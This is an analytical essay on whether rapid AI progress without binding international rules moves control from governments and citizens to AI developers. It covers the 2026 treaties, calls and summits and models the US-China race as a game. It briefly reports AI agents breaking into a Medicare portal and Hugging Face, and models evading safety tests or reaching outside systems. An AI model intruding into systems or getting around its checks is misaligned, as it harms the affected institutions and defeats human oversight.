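# Whether Rapid AI Progress Without Shared International Rules Erodes the Influence of Governments and Citizens

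## What the claim says and how influence can be measured

AI systems are improving faster than countries can agree on rules for them, and many officials, scholars and technology executives conclude that control over AI's effects on society is passing from governments and their publics to the companies that build it. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, was running the agent internally. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had a record of the intrusion by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, and that the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after that.

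Influence here means the ability to change what happens with AI. A ministry can receive a briefing, a public can have its comments collected by a company, and a state can hold a legal power it doesn't use, all without having any influence. The systems at issue are mostly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers are the companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Shared international rules are requirements that several states have accepted, whether binding (a treaty) or voluntary (a declaration). The erosion argument is the claim that fast progress without such rules moves control over AI's effects to the developers. It covers both governments and citizens, whose influence can change separately. For example, a government could gain more control over AI companies in ways its voters never hear about.

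### The erosion argument in four steps

1. AI capabilities grow faster than governments make rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets models that improve from month to month against major laws that take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some current rules, for example, attach duties to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by spending more computation while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

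2. Without shared rules, no state can act alone at a bearable cost. Its laws stop at its borders, and a company that dislikes them can move its work to a more permissive country, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes regulators as caught between two errors: if they act too swiftly they constrain innovation or drive it abroad, and if they act too slowly they expose their citizens to risk. Systems built elsewhere reach those citizens anyway.

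3. The open decisions therefore fall to developers. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, lists them as what firms build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when they release it. He points to the Global Digital Compact, which the United Nations adopted in 2024. In it states committed themselves to bring their own digital laws into line with international law, but merely "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

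4. Those decisions are hard to reverse. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running years ahead. Habits harden along with investments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of early US hearings on AI, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made."

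Each of these steps needs its own evidence, which may support some and not others. The gap in speed would do little on its own, since a slow legislature can still stop a product with one broad statute. The disadvantages of acting alone turn slowness into a transfer of control, and they surely differ between the United States and, say, New Zealand. The argument implies that international rules are the remedy, but these usually take longer to agree than national ones, so a government that waits for them falls further behind.

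It is also not obvious that the influence governments lose passes to the developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Each firm can hold back its own work but not its rivals'. If that is right, developers choose what they build next but no one controls how fast the whole field moves, so the third step is only partly true.

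### Four objects and three tests

An actor can influence what developers build, when they release it, how people and organisations use it, and who gains or loses as a result. Chesterman's list covers building and release but includes little about use. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) recommends that policymakers separate who may release or scale a dangerous capability from who may authorise a particular business to act with it. It would keep strong duties on model providers but warns against treating those duties as a complete substitute for authority at the point of use.

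A state with no AI companies can still influence how AI is used. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) draws a comparison with genetically modified crops in the 1990s, which governments regulated without trying to match the research of biotechnology firms. They decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand. The same approach would let a government set terms for AI in hospitals, credit or public benefits. Whether those terms also change what developers build probably depends on the size of the market, since a firm will redesign a product for a large market but may skip a small one.

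Gains and losses are harder to trace to any single decision. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI-driven robots, notes that control rests with the makers while the social impact falls downstream, and that work can change task by task without the change appearing in job statistics. Taxes, benefits and labour law affect the outcome here at least as much as AI law does.

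To tell whether an actor had influence over a decision, we can ask whether it could have blocked the decision, whether it knew in time, and whether the outcome changed when it objected. These questions closely follow Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control as a capacity, held by identifiable people and institutions, to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and constrain what follows "while intervention can still alter the outcome."

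An actor can pass one test and fail the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe independent evaluators of AI models as able to look and warn but not to stop anything. Knowledge in time is the easiest of the three to measure, because it depends on dates. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes tracking reporting latency, the delay before an event reaches those who have to deal with it, and the time institutions take to respond. In the Medicare case the latency was nearly twelve weeks. On the test of changed outcomes, Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that a power to stop that nobody has used or tried out "is a claim, not a fact." They also advise against using the number of stops as a score, and consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything.

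Chesterman reports that in 2026 the Trump administration provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but made it voluntary and classified the benchmarking. This arrangement may well pass the test of whether officials know in time, but they cannot use it to block a release, and outsiders cannot tell whether an objection ever changed one.

If a developer drops a plan because it expects a ban, there is no objection to record, so counting objections will understate the influence of states that companies fear. The tests can also overstate influence when a company presents something it meant to do anyway as a concession.

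### Lost, never held, or unused

An actor that fails the tests today has lost influence only if it would have passed them at some earlier date. Most of the world never would have, at least on building and release. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Almost every other state gets its AI through foreign cloud services and programming interfaces, and its access depends on the decisions of foreign firms and governments. These states were also mostly absent from the rule-making. Chesterman cites a UN count from 2024 in which seven rich states belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives and a hundred others belonged to none.

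Even Washington has lost influence only relative to its role in earlier technologies. Kim contrasts AI with the internet, which began in 1969 as a Defense Department project. Public agencies set its research agenda and protocols, and private firms later built on that foundation. With large language models, private firms laid the foundation themselves, and industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024. Kim writes that governments are losing influence and visibility into where the technology is going, but by her account they were absent when firms built the base layer.

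Citizens are in a similar position. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) identifies a "political community deficit", the absence of any democratic body with authority to determine the principles that govern how AI systems behave. Anthropic has experimented with public input into its models' written principles, and according to the article, this showed that participation is technically feasible. But a company can end such participation when it chooses. Electorates never held this authority, so they cannot have lost it in the strict sense, though citizens may have lost some indirect influence if the governments they elect have lost theirs.

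Governments sometimes have influence that they do not use. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced AI models. Chesterman notes that the next administration declined to enforce these controls and moved to rescind them, while keeping controls on advanced chips.

Some of these cases support the erosion argument even though the government chose not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues relay the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow their own companies. A government that holds back for this reason is formally free to act, but its restraint is what the second step of the argument predicts. The test is whether the government would have acted if its rivals had accepted the same rule. If so, the lack of international rules caused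 its restraint. If it held back because it welcomed fast progress for its own sake, a treaty would not have changed its decision.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The argument begins with a version of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up. As a result, sometimes no law applies, and sometimes an old law applies badly. Chesterman's examples of old laws that apply badly are maritime rules that long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and traffic laws that make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Lawmakers must amend both before autonomous ships and cars can operate.

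Regulating in a hurry can also do harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the common view that the pacing problem forces policymakers to choose between acting too early, with too little information, and not acting at all. Chesterman gives an example of each: the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments are still struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. *Law Proofing the Future* suggests that broadly worded statutes, such as those that forbid an "unreasonable" speed, can make this choice less stark. Detailed rules are expensive to write and go out of date, whereas courts interpreting broad statutes can usually respond to new facts sooner than a legislature can. But broad wording makes it harder for companies to know in advance what the law requires.

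*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed specialists in European AI governance over several rounds. Most thought AI would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. One objected that the lag is "not universally true" and that regulation exists to set out values to which new technologies must conform. The survey measures opinion, and the objection is about the purpose of law as much as its speed.

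David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a deeper difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that the harms exist or are coming and can still change the technology. Early on they lack the knowledge, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

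Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because a parliament that could pass a law overnight in 1908 still would not have known what to write. The difference matters for AI because its developers also lack knowledge. Kim observes that frontier laboratories scale up their models, watch what emerges and adjust, without fully understanding what the models can do. This lack of knowledge also weighs against the erosion argument's remedy, since states that agreed on detailed international rules now would be fixing them at the stage when they know least.

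Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. He also advised keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling think later writers quote the dilemma but neglect the rest of his work, which was about letting people usually excluded from decisions shape the direction of innovation, despite pressure from incumbent interests. Read that way, the dilemma concerns citizens as much as regulators. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that early in a technology's development nobody can measure what this will cost or save, because that takes the predictions Collingridge ruled out. Croy thinks people can predict some consequences of most technologies with some reliability.

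Governments have controlled some past technologies better than the strongest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that predates today's models, finds that regulation often lags and then catches up, as it did with car exhaust, which governments began to clean up only after millions of polluting vehicles were in use. Control has worked well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, and where a few competent operators ran the risky facilities, as with nuclear power and civil aviation. The article counts catching up as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. It places AI among the hard cases, which are diffuse and weakly defined technologies whose risks depend on how people use them. That description fits the use of AI better than its development. Only a few firms train frontier models, which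 makes development and release look more like the nuclear case, and a determined state might control them even if it could not follow every use.

### Where the rival views disagree

One opposing view is that governments keep the decisive powers over markets, chips, infrastructure and AI firms, and that developers decide only what governments allow. Others argue that global rules would weaken the citizens they are meant to protect, because such rules would move decisions further from voters than national laws do. A third view accepts that AI's capabilities are advancing quickly but holds that its effects on economies and societies arrive slowly enough for ordinary politics to shape them.

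## The international rules on AI that exist at the end of 2026

The second step of the erosion argument, that no state can act alone without unacceptable losses, matters less if states have already agreed on common rules. They have agreed on many texts, but hardly any are binding. According to UN News' *AI explained*, more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines for AI exist worldwide, and a UN scientific panel found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested. The table lists the main international ones by date.

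| Instrument | Date | Who accepted it | What it requires | Binding? | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Cooperation on understanding and managing AI risks | No | No penalty |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Developers | Published plans for handling severe risks | No | No penalty |
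| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU ratified | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Only once in force, and only on those that ratify | Nothing yet |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | UN General Assembly | States align their digital laws with international law | No | No penalty |
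| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or Britain | Inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI, in general terms | No | No penalty |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 2025 and July 2026 | UN General Assembly | Nothing; the panel reports and states discuss | No | Not applicable |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission's president | Testing before release, common standards, study of a new institution | No | No penalty |
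| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | The US and China | Contact about serious AI incidents | Not a treaty | No known penalty |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | Six to nine states and nine or ten companies | Disclosure, evaluation, shutdown mechanisms | No | No penalty |

### A treaty that is not yet in force

The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its members negotiated for two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, and adopted the text in May 2024. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, governments that join must ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions and set transparency requirements, such as labelling AI-generated content.

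The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden. Britain, Canada and Japan have also signed, but none of the four has ratified. China has not signed.

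Once in force, the convention would apply to developers only through the laws of the states that join. Each party must address the risks that private companies create, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking other appropriate measures. Norway has chosen to apply the treaty's obligations, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU declared that it will use its AI Act to meet its duties on private companies, so ratification probably adds little to what companies selling AI in Europe already have to do.

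### The United Nations

The Global Digital Compact has far wider support than the convention. The General Assembly adopted it as an annex to a resolution, so it is a political commitment for states and only a request to companies. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes international commitments on AI in general as soft law, meaning agreed texts without legal force. He also argues that states remain the decisive actors in this diplomacy. Companies and civil society groups attend, but states set the agenda, negotiate the texts and carry them out. This is some evidence against the erosion argument on rule-making, but it doesn't show that states control the technology, since they can be fully in charge of drafting a text that requires nothing of developers.

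In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence and serve in a personal capacity. Its preliminary report came out shortly before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for member states, opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to the report, developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, and many developing countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, in September. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can require anything of a state or a company, but the panel could help governments without their own AI experts learn of a risk in time to act.

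Both bodies are partly a response to very uneven participation. In 2024 the UN looked at seven main AI governance initiatives and found that 118 of 193 states, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them. Only seven states had joined all of them, but that figure is a little misleading because one initiative was a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, and no other state could have joined it. That restriction does not explain why 118 states had joined none. Every UN member can now take part in the Global Dialogue, which lets the 118 be consulted but does not yet give them influence. Attendance may also be thin, since Natorski finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant initiatives.

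### The summits

Britain began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both accepted the summit's declaration, which stressed an "urgent need to understand and collectively manage potential risks" (IAPP, *AI safety agreement draws global support*). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers made their own promises, which the table lists. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Canada, China, India and Japan were among the signatories of a statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain did not sign. A British spokesperson said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security (HCAMag, *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*). A summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026, and the next should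 take place in Geneva in June 2027.

Separate meetings on military AI have not achieved much more. Natorski mentions a 2023 summit on responsible military AI that produced a "call for action", and long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons in which states have struggled to agree.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others to download. Around the same time, other models got around safety tests or gained access to outside systems. On 21 September, at the start of the UN's annual gathering in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal that cited such cases.

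The page lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives 21 countries and names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the leading AI powers that are missing. The call remains open to others.

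The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that triggers a review or a duty.

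The leaders use the word "mandatory" in a request to companies, but a company can't impose a legal duty on itself. The leaders could have promised to pass testing laws at home, which needs no treaty, but did not. They also don't say where the thresholds should lie. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency or testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate all of this later.

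Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the delay. He said people are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He expects a worldwide agreement to take years, during which the companies can carry on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thinks the EU and the US government could rein in the leading providers now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer intrusion, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. If he is right, governments still have some of the influence they appear to have lost but are not using it.

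### The Security Council meeting

Two days later, on 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. France initiated the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. This time three chief executives briefed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The fourth outside speaker was Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel.

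Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) quotes him as saying "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone."

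Amodei first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then called for evaluation and verification systems, so that states could see what frontier models can do and check that others were keeping their commitments. Finally, he asked for common global tests for misuse and loss of control, and for a system to notify states of incidents that affect global security.

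Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted companies to hand over full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He was the most worried about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he recommended more open-source AI as a remedy.

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, which would help governments learn of them in time, as Australia's government failed to do in the Medicare case. In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked for a body that could stop a release, although Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them aligned, monitored and safe.

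The governments' replies were general. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Barrot called for an international framework. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) quotes his appeal to set the rules of "this new age" within the United Nations and together with companies. It also suggests that France may have stayed out of the Finnish-Norwegian call because it wanted to launch its own text. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The United States opposed a global regulator. Security Council resolutions can bind every UN member, but the United States is one of five states that can veto them,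 so the Council cannot adopt binding rules of this kind for now.

Citizens had almost no part in the meeting. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, observes that Bengio was the only outside speaker who did not come from the industry. Apart from member states' representatives, no women spoke, nor did anyone from the Global South or civil society. The organisers could have invited the panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The article adds that the Council's peace and security mandate left out AI's effects on work, inequality and young people's mental health, which many people already feel.

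### Washington and Beijing

Rules covering only the United States and China would cover most frontier AI. Before Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026, officials from both countries discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, Arab News reports. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) later reported that Washington had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

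The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

An incident channel between two governments may be more useful in an emergency than a declaration with sixty signatures, because both governments have some power over the companies involved. But other states have no access to the channel, and it sets no limit on what developers build. If an American model broke into a Brazilian ministry's computers, Brazil would still depend on the company or Washington to inform it.

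### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The resulting text appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the September call, it also has companies among its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

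Governments have published conflicting lists of the signatories. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that Canada lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the company Sakana AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) describes the British and Japanese prime ministers as taking part in the meeting but doesn't mention either of them signing. The six countries on both lists are therefore certain, but the other three are doubtful. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although Bessent joined the discussion.

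The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies had not released. However, the text sets no conditions under which a developer must shut a model down.

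Other passages are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which largely leaves the choice to them. They "acknowledge" the risk that users will strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parties recognise the value of stronger arrangements for incident reports and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. OpenAI could have signed these passages in June and still not told Australia about the Medicare intrusion until September.

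The parties also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The commitment can be no stronger than those national standards, and the most important authorities for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American. The United States did not sign, and the federal pre-release review of frontier models that Chesterman describes is voluntary.

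Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The criticism seems right about enforcement, but the call could still have some effect if the evaluation results do appear in a standard format, because outsiders could then compare developers and see which had published nothing.

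### What binds whom

At the end of 2026 no multilateral treaty devoted to AI is in force. Until the Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force, its signatories have only a very limited duty under international law not to defeat its purpose. General international law also applies to what states do with AI, for example in war, but states did not develop it with AI in mind.

The EU's AI Act is the only shared set of AI rules backed by penalties. All 27 member states have accepted it, and it binds companies from anywhere that sell AI in the EU. Outside the EU, developers are subject to the national laws of the places where they operate and to their own promises. The two autumn calls placed no legal duties on the states that signed them. Kenya, for instance, is outside the EU and has not signed the convention, so a Kenyan harmed by a frontier model can rely only on Kenyan law and on Kenya's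 ability to enforce it against a company in San Francisco.

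## The case that control is passing to AI developers

States have agreed to almost no binding rules on AI, but each government could still regulate it at home. The argument that governments are losing influence to companies has to explain why they mostly don't. The best-known explanation comes from Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who studies global risk, and Mustafa Suleyman was running an AI developer, Inflection AI, when they wrote it. They describe a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have the kind of power within their own domains that once belonged to states. Their paradox is that the speed of AI progress makes rules urgent but also harder to write. They predicted that for at least the next few years a handful of private businesses would largely determine AI's path, "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels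 or Washington do."

Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. Chesterman grants that the modern firms have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. He draws more cautious conclusions than Bremmer and Suleyman. In his October 2026 review essay, he writes that states still matter, but that their authority no longer lines up with the most important sources of power.

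The argument that control is passing to AI developers depends on four mechanisms: race pressure between states, firms' ability to relocate, knowledge that only developers hold, and dependence on a few suppliers. The developers' size alone would not prove the case, since states regulate very large banks and oil companies.

### Race pressure between states

A government that fears falling behind a rival will hesitate to slow its own companies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. At a 2025 US Senate hearing on AI, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wants stronger regulation but says that the race with China makes it harder to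 slow down, according to GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026).

China has also loosened some rules. Its 2023 draft regulations for generative AI would have required a licence before any launch. The final version dropped that requirement but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. Abiri cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives because it does not deliberate in public.

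Companies, which benefit when governments leave decisions open, also add to the pressure. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state-level AI laws could undermine national security, while Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Abiri thinks this language turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival. That would weaken citizens as well as regulators, since voters can hardly weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule if they are told that national survival is at stake.

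### The race as a two-country game

Suppose two countries each choose strict or loose rules for their AI developers. The table shows one country's payoff under three sets of assumptions. The same table applies to the other country.

| Its own rules | The other country's rules | Basic game | Penalty of 2 for loose rules | Smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Loose | Strict | 4 | 2 | 2 |
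| Strict | Loose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loose | Loose | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better with loose rules whatever the other does. If the other country is strict, a loose country gets 4 instead of 3. If the other is loose, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both countries therefore choose loose rules and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been strict.

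Now suppose that inspectors can check each country's rules and that a loose country loses 2 points, perhaps through sanctions or a cut in its supply of chips. Against a strict country, a country then gets 2 points with loose rules and 3 with strict ones. Against a loose country, it gets −1 with loose rules and 0 with strict ones, so strict rules are better in both cases. Loose rules gain a country only 1 point in the basic game, so a penalty of 2 deters it as long as the inspectors catch it more than half the time.

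The smaller-prize game involves no punishment. The payoff for being the only loose country falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a lead in AI lasts only a few months, or because the winner suffers from its own carelessness. A country facing a strict rival now does best to be strict too, getting 3 instead of 2, so once both are strict neither wants to change. But a country that expects its rival to be loose does better to be loose too, getting 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these numbers, strict rules have the higher expected payoff for a country that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be strict. Each country therefore needs to trust that the other will be strict, and inspections help by providing that trust.

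### Which version fits the United States and China

Bremmer and Suleyman write that Washington and Beijing both see AI as zero-sum and regard a pause as unilateral disarmament. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this view in a formula: a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's. If that fraction is one and the two countries are equally capable, each scores zero whether both regulate strictly or both regulate loosely, so by this measure neither would gain from a treaty.

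Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust dilemma instead. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would bring decisive military advantage, racing towards it makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, so a state that wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), gives the point at which one game becomes the other. Building alone is worthwhile only while the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W+D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of the catastrophe. The threshold is 10 per cent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

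Which game applies therefore depends on how large governments think the prize is and how bad they think a disaster would be, whether or not they are right. Abiri's evidence suggests that the prize is smaller than the race rhetoric implies, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. President Trump evidently disagrees. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper also concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence."

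The two governments may therefore face different payoffs. Suppose the United States sees a prize of 4 and China sees a prize of 2. Loose rules are then America's best choice whatever China does, and China, expecting this, does best to choose loose rules too. One government that believes in the larger prize is enough to start a race, and reassurance from the other side won't end it. Ending it would require a change in Washington's payoffs, through either a penalty or a lower estimate of what winning is worth.

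The smaller-prize game seems to fit both countries on narrower subjects. For instance, neither gains much if the other is careless about AI-designed biological weapons, and the incident channel they announced in September suits a problem of trust. But four days after Xi's visit to the White House, GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) reported Bremmer's view that the two countries appeared to be heading for confrontation over AI as a whole.

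### What the game leaves out

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models each country as one player. It explicitly assumes that governments guide the choices and can always speed up by shifting resources away from reducing risk. If control is passing to AI developers, this assumption is wrong. A government may agree to strict rules and then fail to carry them out if companies set the pace.

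Companies can also be stuck in the same game with one another. For firms within one country, a national law can serve as the verified penalty, so no treaty is necessary. This is a weakness in the argument, because most leading developers are American and Congress could bind them all. The argument therefore depends on race pressure being the reason it has not done so.

More players make agreement harder. Bremmer and Suleyman hold that global rules are only as good as the worst-governed country, because a single dangerous model could do enormous damage from anywhere. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, sets out five conditions for a structural tragedy:

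- several independent players
- choices that harm others
- a gain from defecting whatever the others do
- a result that is worse for everyone than cooperation
- no easy way to enforce an agreement

Dasdan finds all five conditions in AI and thinks that coordination is harder than it was for nuclear weapons, partly because civilian and military uses are hard to separate and compliance is hard to check. But in the smaller-prize game a country gains nothing by defecting from a strict partner, so the third condition fails. His conclusion therefore depends on the case for the basic game. He supports it with the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, but two armies already at war are a poor guide to how governments behave at peace.

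Countries also start from unequal positions, but even equally advanced states may race to develop AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race, where a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that two equally advanced states will race when they judge the harm from a catastrophe to be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they will pause only if they trust each other. Above that range, each will pause even if the other races.

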